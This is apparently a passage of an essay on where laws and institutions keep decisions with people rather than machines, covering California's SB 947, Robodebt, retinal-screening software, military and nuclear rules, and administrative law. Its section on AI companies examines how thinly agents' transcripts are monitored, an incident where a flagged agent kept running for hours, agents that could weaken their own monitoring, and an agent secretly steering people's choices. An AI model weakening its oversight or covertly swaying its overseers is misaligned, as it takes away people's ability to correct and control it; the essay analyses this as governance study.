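California has set a narrower limit, which covers discipline and dismissal at work. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, a person must first corroborate its output with other information, such as the employee's work, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. Employers can't use output that the reviewer can't corroborate. When they do use the output, the employee receives a written notice and can ask for a description of the data.

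SmarterArticles warns that reviewers may check the machine's conclusion against the machine's own numbers. That could happen if the personnel file is mostly automated productivity scores, but an employer that talks to witnesses and looks at the work would give its reviewer the independent information a good review needs. Enforcement may be a bigger problem. Penalties are at most $500 per violation, and only public officials can bring a case. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $120. Even at the maximum penalty, complying saves an employer money only if the chance of a fine is above 24%.

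SmarterArticles also describes Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore, which dismissed about 300 of its 2,500 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. Amazon's lawyer wrote that its system generated terminations without input from supervisors, but the company said supervisors could override it. At $500 each, fines for all of these dismissals would have totaled about $150,000.

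### Robodebt and the invalid calculation

Most of these laws focus on how much a person takes part in the decision, but Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong mainly because its calculation was invalid. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2015, the government compared these reports with annual tax office records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain the difference, the government could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as their income for each fortnight.

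Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income is A$13,000, so averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 (an invented rate), the calculation produces a false overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on benefits, and they receive a demand for A$2,600 they don't owe.

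Staff previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and the automated scheme could start about that many cases in a week. The government unlawfully claimed roughly A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

The software's arithmetic was correct and consistent, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the debts. Officials who applied the same formula by hand would have made the same mistake. Australian law already allowed computer programs to make benefit decisions and treated them as decisions by the head of the department, but that permission did not make the formula lawful.

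Germany allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. The rule suits what Herbert Simon called programmed decisions and excludes many that call for judgement. A formula such as Robodebt's could still seem to qualify, because dividing by 26 involves no discretion, so someone has to check that the formula calculates what the law requires.

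### Medicine

Medical regulators have come closest to granting machines authority based on tested capability. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It screens patients with diabetes, and the result is either referral to a specialist or a return visit in a year.

The trial behind the decision enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a few hours' training, and a specialist centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the people enrolled, 819 had usable results from both sets of images.

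| | More than mild disease | No more than mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |

The software found 87.4% of the patients with disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others, against preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. About 4% of the patients it cleared should have seen a specialist. The trial included only 198 patients with disease, so the software's true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 82%.

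The trial did not test whether the software was better than a specialist working in the same clinics. But the FDA noted that about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, so for many patients the alternative was no examination. Software that misses one case in eight can do a lot of good for those patients, though it might do harm in a clinic where specialists already examine everyone carefully.

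The FDA also limited the device's use to adults without a previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, and to a particular camera. The software can reject images that are too poor to read. The maker has said that it carries malpractice insurance, which partly settles who pays for a mistake.

In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with the company Doctronic under which an AI system could renew some patients' existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The programme covered about 190 common medicines and excluded injections, drugs for attention disorders and painkillers with a high risk of abuse. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could handle that class alone.

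The list of excluded medicines is based on the stakes, while the 250 reviews test the system's capability. By the 3/p rule, 250 reviews without a serious mistake would rule out only failure rates above 1.2%. A class with 10,000 renewals a year could still have more than 100 serious mistakes among them. Doctronic also reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is useful evidence of its medical knowledge, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint differs from noticing that an old prescription has become dangerous. Random checks after the first 250 would be better than assuming the system needs no further review.

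### Military force

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve each target.

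US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before it is developed and again before it is used in the field. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they don't select people as targets. A person who had to approve each interception of an incoming missile might respond too late. The amount of human control required therefore depends partly on the stakes and partly on how fast people can act, and the word "appropriate" leaves commanders a good deal of freedom.

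Governments have been much firmer about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States committed to keeping a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can verify the other's practice, so the statement is a political commitment rather than an enforceable limit.

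The case for reserving nuclear launch decisions for people holds however well machines think, because nobody can collect thousands of real launch decisions to measure a failure rate, and a mistake could kill millions of people with no chance of correction. In 1983, Soviet warning equipment reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, treated it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Delay and doubt are valuable when acting on a false alarm could kill so many people, though one officer's good decision doesn't show that people are reliable in such a crisis.

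In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on the military's use of AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that they might one day be important for defence. He argued that mass surveillance conflicts with democratic values. Better models would therefore weaken his case against autonomous weapons but not against mass surveillance, which they would make easier.

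The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the military acts within the law. In February, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in California suspended these measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related one. The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments should set military policy, but a supplier that knows its product is unreliable for some use also has good reason not to sell it for that use.

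### What AI companies leave to people

AI companies set most of the boundaries on machine authority in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Their paper, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describes how far companies have passed research and engineering to agents, and distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it.

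Agents now write over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, but decision-making is the work that has shifted to them least. People still set the broad research directions, and senior staff still approve consequential steps such as releasing a model. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, which means that it completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Anthropic reported no measured part of this work in which Claude was fully autonomous. The summary of *Handoff* nevertheless cites the 26% figure as evidence that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions.

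Pistillo and colleagues also state that people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. This figure is less precise than it looks, and it combines different measures from two companies. OpenAI's reports imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' recorded runs went to a person for review. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of these, or between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the total. "Less than 0.01%" is therefore true of Anthropic, but 0.01% is at least 100 times the share that people read there.

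These percentages cover only safety reviews of agents' transcripts, not other kinds of human checking. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that people reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases, including most of the important code used directly to develop models. In the same report, Anthropic gave a figure of about 10,000 flags a week, a tenth of the August figure. The rise may come from more use, wider monitoring or a change in what the monitors flag, so it doesn't show that bad behaviour rose tenfold.

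Reviewing a tiny share of transcripts could be enough if the monitors pick the right 50, much as the Swedish software directed radiologists to the riskiest scans. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic had not extensively tested its later steps, in which software summarises the flagged transcripts and people review some of them. The February report also gives reason to doubt some everyday checks. Most employees automatically approved code changes and simple commands, and those who reviewed commands were easy to mislead, probably because they so rarely found anything malicious.

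A reviewer also needs the power to stop an agent quickly. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A large incident could also overwhelm reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flagged transcripts would take almost two years to read, although a company would presumably assign more staff in an emergency.

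No company has published a full list of decisions it will reserve for people however capable its agents become. Pistillo and colleagues suggest the list could include approving a costly training run, deploying a model, weakening the oversight of agents and pausing development. They want companies to report the list to government, along with any case where an agent made a reserved decision.

The case for reserving decisions about oversight for people is particularly strong. If agents could weaken their own monitoring, they could widen their authority without permission. That would be a problem even if they were right about every experiment, because nobody could then reliably withdraw their authority. The case for having people decide on every large training run is weaker. If a company had good evidence that agents chose such runs better than its staff, a person could set the budget and safety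 conditions and let the agents choose.

Unless companies publicly commit to keeping certain decisions with people, competition may push them to leave more decisions to machines. Anthropic reported that Claude's work sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people, so a rival that stopped waiting could work faster. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but not which ones.

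| Boundary | What it mainly follows | What better machines would change |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, the UK's 2025 Act, AI Act Article 14 | Stakes | Nothing unless lawmakers amend them |
| California's SB 947 | Stakes, and the principle that a person should check before a dismissal | Nothing unless lawmakers amend it |
| Autonomous retinal screening | Capability | New trials could justify wider use |
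| Utah's prescription renewals | Stakes for excluded medicines, capability for the rest | More classes could pass the first 250 reviews |
| Directive 3000.09 | Stakes and speed | Officials might approve more weapons |
| Nuclear launch | Stakes and principle | Very little |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Capability for weapons, principle for surveillance | The objection to autonomous weapons would weaken |
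| AI companies' release decisions | Mostly company policy | Companies could move the boundary themselves |

Retinal screening and Utah's renewals are the only rows in which an authority tied permission to a measured result. Under most of the other rules, a company that wants more authority for its machine has little reason to collect good evidence, because the evidence wouldn't change what the rule allows.

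### Borrowing from administrative law

Governments already give authority to bodies that they can't fully check. Legislatures create expert agencies to regulate medicines, air pollution and banks, and these agencies know more about their subjects than the politicians and judges who oversee them. An agency may also drift from its purpose, for example by becoming too close to the industry it regulates. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that delegating to AI raises much the same two problems, and that American administrative law offers ways to manage them. Caputo writes about delegating the governance of AI itself, but most of these methods would also suit other decisions.

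When Congress gives an agency power, it must also provide an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses it. American courts have applied this requirement loosely, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for breaching it only in 1935. A company that adopted the requirement for a machine would need a stricter version, with limits that someone could check. An instruction to "manage our safety risks" would be too vague. It would be much better to state an acceptable level of risk and ask the machine to propose which test scores should trigger a full safety evaluation.

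Courts expect Congress to explicitly authorise an agency to decide questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might similarly need to design critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous military AI, or at least give detailed instructions for them. He also thinks a company could reasonably let an AI work out a risk threshold if an accountable person made the final decision to accept it. This is compatible with his first suggestion, but it relies on that person being willing to reject the AI's proposal. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time.

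Courts also require agencies to give their real reasons and to consider the evidence. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected a decision to scrap a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could notice this omission without being experts in car engineering. Caputo proposes that AI systems explain their decisions in a similar way, for instance when they divide a limited budget for safety testing among possible risks. People would still have to approve any very large shift in the budget.

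A language model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning will eventually give a better guarantee than courts have with human officials, which is possible but unproven. Testers can already do a simpler check by changing a fact and running the same decision again, which they can't do with an official who remembers the case. If an agent's stated reason for refusing a refund is a missing receipt, it should usually approve the same request with a receipt attached.

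Agencies must usually publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments before adopting them. This can take months, which is too slow for a single refund or eye referral but suitable for choosing a standard that a machine will apply to thousands of cases. People on benefits who didn't know the law could still have told the Australian government that the averages were wrong, because their income changed from one fortnight to the next.

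The comparison with agencies has limits, which Caputo partly acknowledges. A minister can dismiss an official, and officials care about their careers and reputations. Agencies also work slowly enough for a court to intervene before all the damage is done, whereas an AI agent may make thousands of decisions in an afternoon. Anyone who applies these tests to an AI agent therefore also needs a way to suspend it while someone examines a complaint.

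Robodebt also shows that administrative law fails if the government can ignore rulings against it. From March 2017, members of a review tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so those cases never reached a court that could bind it, and it kept using the method against other people. It did not concede in the Federal Court until November 2019.
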